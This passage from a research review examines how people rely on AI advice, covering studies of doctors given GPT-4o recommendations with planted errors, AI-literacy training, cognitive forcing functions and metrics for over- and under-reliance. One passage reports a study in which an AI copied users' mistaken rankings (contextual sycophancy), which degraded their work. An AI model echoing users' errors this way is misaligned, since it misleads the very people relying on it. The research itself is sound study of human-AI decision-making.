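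Written reasons seem to have affected the tutors more than the crowd workers. Adding them to the verdict increased errors on wrong advice by 9 points for tutors and 4 for crowd workers. Tutors may be more open to an argument in the language of their profession than to a bare verdict. But Chen and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two groups responded differently to reasons, and each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition.

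### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked at self-knowledge directly. In a two-step experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. The table groups participants by whether that estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

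| | Underrated themselves | Accurate | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves took less advice, which fits the idea that overconfidence causes under-reliance. However, luck partly determined who was in each group. Someone who does unusually badly on six questions is more likely to have overestimated their score, and someone who does unusually well to have underestimated it. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from how He and colleagues formed the groups.

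The same problem affects their test of a tutorial, in which people answered four more questions and learned why their wrong answers were wrong. Afterwards, the scores of people who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55% correct on a new set of questions. The scores of those who had overrated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the first group feel superior to the AI. But both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as they would have without any tutorial if their first scores had been partly luck. The before-and-after tests can't rule this out because they included only people who had taken the tutorial.

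Language models may make it even harder for people to judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which people did about 3 points better on law school admission questions with a model's help, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most when they work without AI, but that pattern was flat or absent when people used it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance more than novices did.

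### Doctors and language models

An early trial suggested that doctors gain little from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to the now outdated GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

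Newer trials test the opposite risk by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

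Doctors offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of doctors in each group chose to consult the model. The trial shows that errors in a model's advice can still mislead trained doctors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

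*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to reduce the damage. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

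Only the traffic light could indicate which recommendations were wrong, but the trial tested both cues together, so their effects can't be separated. The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both. The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice, because other models often share the mistakes a model makes by itself but are unlikely to share an error that a researcher inserted.

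Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model between July and September 2024. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of the recorded encounters, and more than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, some of which may overlap with those 115, the final notes removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first version. The review can't show how the clinicians would have done without the model.

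### Whether AI training prevents over-reliance

Warning people about AI is not enough by itself. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which some final-year school students read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. They and a control group then solved maths puzzles with the help of recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this and, according to a University of Warwick summary, made students ignore more of the correct advice.

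In two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau, described by the German research centre TRR 318, a general instruction to be sceptical also failed to improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. As with the earlier warning about an overconfident AI, people may become more suspicious without learning which answers to suspect.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, a now outdated model. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

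The trained students accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students, but both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting a poor prompt, the trained students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot was right also differed more between good and poor prompts. They seem to have been better at telling good prompts from poor ones, rather than more distrustful in general.

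The comparison was not randomised, though, because whole classes either attended the workshop or did not. Another 27 students attended but missed the test, which could have changed the make-up of the trained group. Many of the poor prompts also had a visible flaw. Puppart and Aru's students had to spot wrong answers to well-written questions, which is probably harder than spotting a missing detail in a question.

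Training users can also change the advice they get. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a study that taught people about AI and how to write prompts. Afterwards the AI copied their mistaken rankings less often, but their errors still appeared in its answers and made both the advice and their final work worse. Less skilled users give an AI more mistakes to copy, so its agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, even though they most need a check.

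Asking people how much they know about AI may not reveal who has these skills. In a review of AI-literacy measures, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) counted 13 scales based on self-ratings and three that test performance. In the French study, students' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

### Why the results conflict

Less experienced people often gain most from AI. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, found that a language model's support raised correct treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant gain. The junior doctors also had more room to improve, so their gains don't necessarily mean they were better at judging the advice.

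*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) found that neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, nor experience with AI tools reliably predicted which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI. Job titles and years of service may be poor measures of skill. Studies that compare specialists with non-specialists also include a much wider range of ability than studies of radiologists alone, so they are more likely to detect an effect.

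Experts also judge a cue against what they expect to see. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explanations did not make doctors follow an AI's prescribing advice significantly more often than the advice alone did. Several doctors said that the variables listed in the explanation made little physiological sense, which a layperson would probably not have noticed. Their doubts could have meant that the model was wrong, but a model can also find a real pattern that doctors don't yet know about, in which case the same doubts would lead them to reject good advice.

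An expert's expectations can also let errors through. In the first X-ray experiment, wrong advice did the most damage when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors are known to miss things. Experts can catch an AI's mistakes only where they don't tend to make the same mistakes themselves.

High stakes might make professionals check more carefully, but most of these trials used written cases or online images, where a mistake harmed nobody. They also provide little evidence about clinicians with a queue of patients and no time to check.

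The relative skill of person and AI also changes as AI improves. In the example at the start of this section, a user who was right 90% of the time was wise to override an AI that was right 80% of the time. If a newer system is right 95% of the time and its errors are still independent of the user's, it will be right in 68% of their disagreements. An expert who learned to trust their own judgement over the older system's would be wrong to override the new one unless they had another reason to doubt its answer.

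## Cognitive load, time pressure and the cost of checking

Even an expert who could catch an AI's mistake needs time to look for it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, and accept it unchecked when the gain doesn't justify the effort. On this view, over-reliance is at least partly a choice rather than a fixed flaw in how people think.

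### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues give their account in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a user thinks the advice is wrong with probability *p*, and that a check would catch and correct an error with probability *d*. Let *B* be the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* the effort of checking, in the same units. Ignoring the risk that a check leads someone to reject right advice, checking is worthwhile when

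p × d × B > c

An explanation can change this by making the check cheaper. If checking costs c₀ without the explanation and c₁ with it, the explanation makes a difference only when

c₁ < p × d × B < c₀

If the expected gain exceeds both costs, the user checks anyway. If it is below both, the user skips the explanation because reading it only adds work.

For example, suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents, the user expects one answer in five to be wrong, and a check always finds the error. The expected gain from checking an answer is then 2 cents.

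| Task and explanation | Cost of checking without it | Cost of checking with it | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, route highlighted | 1 cent | 1 cent | Checks either way |
| Hard maze, route highlighted | 6 cents | 1 cent | Checks only with the explanation |
| Hard maze, route described in words | 6 cents | 5 cents | Accepts the advice either way |

If a right answer were worth 50 cents, the gain would be 10 cents and the user would check every time.

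Since *p* is the user's own estimate, someone who trusts the AI too much will check too little, even if they sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *B* is also what the user personally has at stake, and an employee may do all the work of checking when a mistake would harm a customer instead.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

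The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. Among people who saw only the suggested exit, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too. Accuracy also rose in the hardest mazes, so people weren't simply rejecting more advice.

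Another 170 people got the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They over-relied more than people who had seen it highlighted, and about as much as people who had seen no route. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because the people who saw highlighted routes had taken part in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People evidently reject advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong. But a system that could identify its own mistakes in order to mark them in blue could also correct them.

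In one of the last two experiments, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus, and they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was 50 cents a maze than when it was 1 cent. In the other, 76 people could earn 100 credits by seeing only the AI's suggested exit, or fewer credits by seeing an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation that highlighted the route in a medium-difficulty maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

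These results support the account, but it is hard to test outside mazes because researchers rarely measure directly how much effort checking takes. In two earlier studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to vary difficulty by asking questions about either one paragraph of Wikipedia or five. They stopped both early because there seemed to be no large effect, and concluded that people could easily skim five paragraphs. That may be true, but if researchers can decide after a study how much effort a task took, the account can explain almost any result.

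Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a wrong route always crosses a wall. By contrast, the explanations from the AI called Theta were as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones, so reading them was unlikely to expose an error.

### Working against the clock

When time is short, each second spent checking is harder to spare, so people should check less. They may then rely on the AI more if they see its advice first, because accepting it saves time. But people who have already answered can also save time by keeping their own answer.

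In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. Usually, 60% of a simulated AI's recommendations were for the best medicine, 20% for one that worked less well, and 20% for a wrong one. Some people saw the advice with the question, some saw it after giving a first answer, and some got a random mix of these two formats and no advice. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per patient.

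In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timers. When the advice came with the question, over-reliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, not a significant difference. But people who had worked with timers kept rushing once the timers were gone, which may have hidden part of the effect.

In the second experiment, 316 people therefore worked either with timers or without them for a full 20 minutes. Time pressure now significantly increased over-reliance on advice that came with the question. Under pressure, people who got advice this way were also quicker and over-relied more than the other groups with AI. Without timers, the three groups did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or over-reliance.

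The extra over-reliance was less harmful than it sounds. Under time pressure, the three groups were about equally accurate. About half of the advice that counted as wrong recommended a medicine that worked and earned half marks, so accepting it to save time could be sensible. The time pressure was also fairly mild. In the first experiment, people without AI took 41 seconds per patient with timers and 63 seconds without, but were about equally accurate in both conditions.

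Some people may be more inclined than others to accept advice. In the second experiment, those who over-relied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well, with or without timers.

Some evidence also suggests that time pressure can reduce reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice. Time pressure increased or decreased their reliance, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. This would make sense if people choose whichever answer takes the least effort. They might also return to their own answer when the advice is hard to interpret, as may have happened when panels of five AIs split 3–2.

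Time pressure can also change which cues people want. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence is quick to use but can't show which predictions to reject.

Cognitive load also depends on how much information people have to process. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) calculated a score for this for each of six displays that people used while making decisions about meals for diabetes. Reflective questions from the AI had the highest score and did not improve accuracy. The AI's confidence levels and charts of past performance shared the lowest score, but the confidence levels improved accuracy while the charts brought no significant improvement. Each display had only 18 users, and the displays differed in content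 as well as load, so the study can't show the effect of load alone.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making the advice easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". Some people had to click a button to see the AI's advice, some had to give their own answer before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

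The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, while people who had a forcing step did so 48% of the time.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
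|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps prevented some over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people seem to have made slightly more mistakes when the AI was right. On these figures, forcing steps would lower accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. They also take time in every case, including the many where the advice is right.

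Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing steps work by making it harder to rely on the AI. Someone who has to wait anyway can check the meal with little extra effort. The designer can't make them check, but a short pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance in the experiment with adaptive explanations described earlier.

People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, and in general they performed best when the AI was wrong with the designs they trusted and liked least. But average ratings of trust and liking were only slightly lower with forcing steps, and neither difference was significant.

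The dislike of the forcing steps came from people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Their average trust was 3.56 out of 5 with the steps and 3.89 without, while people who scored low averaged 3.93 either way. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the people who disliked the steps also benefited most from them.

Evidence is mixed on whether forcing steps give a bigger benefit to people who enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised this group's share of fully correct decisions, which included choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately and did not report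 a test of the difference between them.

Enjoying thinking also didn't protect people from wrong advice. When the advice appeared immediately, people who enjoy thinking picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made different mistakes.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing steps, but two newer studies suggest the details of the step matter. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI, an outdated face-recognition model from 2015, was still right 92.5% of the time on these photographs.

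In the first of three experiments, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict at once or could ask for it, which they did in 27% of cases. They followed it more often when they had asked. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice that would have helped them, so overall accuracy did not change significantly.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but in some cases had to ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the two faces. This time they followed the AI less often when they asked. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they are unsure of their own judgement, but ask for a score when they already doubt the AI's. If so, a request for more information can signal either reliance or suspicion, depending on what the person has already seen.

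In the third experiment, 86 people matched faces with no advice, with immediate advice, and with advice that appeared only if it contradicted their first answer. The table breaks down all the decisions made with each kind of advice.

| Type of error | Advice at once | Advice only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| First answer matched the AI's mistake, so no advice appeared | – | 1.9% |
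| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but leads people to reject or miss more correct advice. That conclusion fits the first experiment better than the third. In the third, people who saw advice only when their answer contradicted the AI's accepted a smaller share of it, partly because they were never shown advice they already agreed with. Across all cases, their final answers matched the AI's more often than when they saw its advice immediately, whether the AI was right or wrong.

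They still used the contradictions fairly well, switching in 59% of cases when the AI was right and in 16% when it was wrong. But they were no more confident when they switched to a right answer than when they made a mistake. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, and each person saw only three wrong predictions under each.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice can increase over-reliance. They asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI correctly predicted the outcome for 11 of them. Half the participants saw its prediction at once, and half gave their own answer first. About half of each group also saw which facts about the student supported the prediction.

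People who answered first had about 60% higher odds of accepting a wrong prediction. Neither explanations nor participants' self-rated knowledge of the subject had a significant effect on over-reliance.

Reported trust showed a different pattern. With explanations, people who answered first rated their trust in the AI at 3.34 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.09 for those who saw the advice immediately. Without explanations, the ratings were 3.20 and 3.25. People who felt they knew the subject trusted the AI more if they answered first, while those who felt unfamiliar with it trusted the AI more if they saw the advice immediately. Measuring only trust would have suggested that the effect of timing depends on the user and on whether the AI gives explanations, but would have missed the rise in over-reliance.

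The cost-benefit account is one way to reconcile this with the meal experiment. Someone who has studied a photograph of a meal can see that the AI has overlooked an ingredient. But studying a case can't show whether a student will drop out, so giving a first answer takes effort without giving people a way to catch the AI's mistake, and *d*, in the symbols above, is low.

Another possibility is that answering first makes disagreement hard to miss. People who see everything at once may barely look at the prediction, whereas people who have just given their own answer see that the AI disagrees and may start to doubt themselves. That would also fit the third face-matching experiment. Both explanations are speculative. Spillner and colleagues also used only four wrong predictions, so the result could depend on those particular students.

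### Checking an organisation's AI adviser

Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund is focused on getting the refund rather than testing the chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies for evidence on how people in this position deal with plausible but false answers. It distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, since a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

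All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Few involved an organisation's own AI adviser in real use, so little is known about how often customers or patients check its answers.

These distinctions closely match the terms of the cost-benefit account. Scepticism raises *p*, and *d* is the chance that verification succeeds. A general warning that AI makes mistakes should raise *p* slightly for every answer, which may not be enough to make any check seem worthwhile. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

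Links to sources seem to work better because they make answers easier to check. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail are also promising, since they prompt people to check mainly the answers that need it. In a 2023 study, they helped people catch errors in three tasks. But none of the reviewed studies compared different kinds of content, so it is unclear whether people check, say, a refund rule more carefully than a hotel description.

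An organisation can also discourage checking by advertising its adviser as reliable, because users may assume someone has already checked the answers. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer could have checked the chatbot's answer there, but would first have needed a reason to doubt it.

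Lawyers' behaviour is harder to explain with the cost-benefit account. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. A lawyer can easily look up a citation, and a false one can be very damaging, so even slight doubt should have made checking worthwhile. Yet by May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. Some of the people responsible may have felt sure the AI was right, but others may never have considered whether to check.

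## Measures that separate better judgement from more trust

A designer who adds source links, warnings or confidence figures to an AI system needs to know whether users have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or just more or less willing to follow it. Most of the usual measures don't distinguish between these effects.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user answering alone gets 60 right, and the two make their errors independently. Both are then right on 48 questions, both are wrong on 8, only the AI is right on 32, and only the user is right on 12. The user keeps any answer the AI agrees with and tosses a coin to decide whether to switch in each of the 44 disagreements. When the designer adds a reassuring badge to every piece of advice, the user starts switching in three-quarters of the disagreements, still at random.

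| Measure | Calculation | Before the badge | After the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 78% | 89% |
| Switching rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 50% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all answers | 70% | 75% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 70% | 85% |
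| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 20% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 50% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the user was right | 50% | 25% |

The user has learned nothing about when the AI is wrong. But the badge would look like a success if a researcher reported only final accuracy, under-reliance or relative AI reliance, and like a failure if they reported only over-reliance or relative self-reliance.

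### Trust questionnaires

A trust score is usually the average of a person's ratings of several statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI". *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. Sixteen used the same established questionnaire, while some others used a single question of their own.

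Questionnaires are easy to run and don't require researchers to know the right answers, but a trust score doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy. An average of 4.4 out of 7 could be too much trust in one system and too little in another. Researchers most often handle this by comparing a more reliable system with a less reliable one and treating trust as calibrated if the more reliable system scores higher. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this test is only relative, since people could rank the two systems correctly and still overestimate both. Correlating trust with reliability doesn't solve the problem, because people's trust may closely follow a system's reliability and still overreact to each change.

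Trust scores also predict behaviour only weakly. Sun reports that they accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's verdicts in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues.

Eighteen of the 96 studies compared people's behaviour with an ideal level of reliance instead. This comparison is closer to what matters in practice, but it doesn't measure trust. Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may hand work to a machine just to have less to do.

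### Agreement, switching and final accuracy

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported an agreement rate and eight a switching rate. The agreement rate can be calculated from final answers alone, but it includes cases where the user and the AI would have agreed anyway. In the example, these make up 56 of the 78 agreements before the badge. The switching rate excludes these cases by using the user's first answer as well, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

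For numerical estimates, the equivalent of the switching rate is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The fraction is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print it upside down.) It doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

Final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. It is what users ultimately care about, but it can rise without any improvement in judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show why for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right with probability *a*, and a person follows a share *F* of its advice without being able to tell right from wrong, their expected accuracy is

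F × a + (1 − F) × (1 − a)

The first term comes from following right advice and the second from overriding wrong advice. Accuracy rises with *F* whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, each 10-point rise in *F* adds 4 points of accuracy. A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often can then match the AI by always following it but can't expect to beat it.

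The same analysis shows that a person who overrides an accurate AI too often cannot outperform it, however well they choose which answers to override. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and someone overrides it in 25. Even if they correct all 10 errors, they also reject 15 right answers and get only 85 cases right.

Schoeffer and colleagues use two imaginary explanations to show that people can reach the same accuracy by relying on an AI in different ways. The AI in their example is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow half its advice at random and are right 50% of the time. Either explanation raises their accuracy to 60%. With the first, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and the 10% they override is all correct advice that they should have followed.

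To tell such cases apart, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance. It runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest accuracy possible given how often a person follows the advice and 1 is the highest. The first explanation scores 1 and the second 0. However, the score also depends on how often people follow advice. With this AI, someone who follows 30% of the advice at random would be right 42% of the time. Accuracy at that rate can range from 0% to 60%, so they would score 0.7. Someone who follows 70% at random would be right 58% of the time, in a range of 40% to 100%, and would score 0.3. Neither person can tell right advice from wrong, so a change in the score may reflect only a change in how willing people are to follow the AI.

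### Eight outcomes and three ways to classify them

In a two-step experiment with yes-or-no questions, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis describe three schools that classify these outcomes differently.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
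| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
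| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional school, which accounts for 10 of the 22 studies, has measures that use only the advice and the final answer. They therefore also work in one-step experiments, where participants give no first answer.

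The appropriateness school, with another 10 studies, counts only the four outcomes in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who introduced this approach, leave out the other four in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, mainly because a person who agreed with the AI from the start may not have relied on it. They also see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis and advice that merely fails to correct a mistake the doctor had already made.

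The two studies in the dominance school assess whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. They keep all eight outcomes, but their labels can be confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which the other two schools treat as what the user should do.

These differences can change results a great deal. Before the badge, the user in the example followed 14 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so over-reliance by the traditional measure was 70%. In eight of those cases, the user had already made the same mistake. If those eight are left out, over-reliance is 50%, because the user gave up 6 of 12 right answers. Another formula, in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, divides those six cases by all 44 disagreements and gives 14%. Anyone comparing over-reliance across papers therefore needs to check how each paper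 calculated it.

Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Researchers who measure only over-reliance will judge any intervention a success if it makes people reject more advice, including correct advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Researchers in the appropriateness school use two measures. Relative AI reliance covers cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the first answer. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

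Schemmer and colleagues tested both measures with 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier, now long outdated, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them. About half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced its classification.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
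| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and relative self-reliance did not change significantly. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the rise. Across both groups, people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, as would be expected if trust made them follow advice whether it was right or wrong.

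Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people in that group also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They rarely switched, and did so about as often for wrong advice (28%) as for right advice (30%). A high score on one measure can therefore reflect a general reluctance to switch. If the two scores add up to about 100%, as they do here and in the badge example, people switch about equally often whether the advice is right or wrong.

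With highlighted words, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This gap was wider than without highlighting, which suggests that people were better at telling right advice from wrong, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy provides stronger evidence, because the advice raised it by 2.5 points when people saw highlighted words and lowered it by 1.6 points when they did not, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The AI was right only half the time, so following it more often could not have produced this gain by itself. Written explanations had a similar effect on reliance in the newer used-car experiment with GPT-5.1.

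Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are most useful together for revealing trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals that started at about 1% or less and extended to 33% for the increase and 25% for the decrease.

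The two scores don't show by themselves whether a person improves on the AI. According to Schemmer and colleagues, that requires

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

The left side is what the person gains by correcting the AI, and the right side is what they lose by rejecting its right answers. In the badge example, the user first gains 6 right answers and loses 16, and later gains 3 and loses 8. Both times, the user would do better by always following the AI. The same scores could be good enough to beat that strategy if the AI were right less often when it and the user disagreed.

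Both measures also depend on the answer people give before they see the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people's tendency to stick with their first answers lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree, so they can't show whether a cue helped someone notice that a shared answer was wrong.

### Sensitivity and criterion

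Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a real signal from noise, such as an aircraft on a radar screen. It distinguishes between how well people can tell signal from noise and how readily they say a signal is there. For AI advice, the signal is that the advice is right, and following the advice is equivalent to saying the signal is there.

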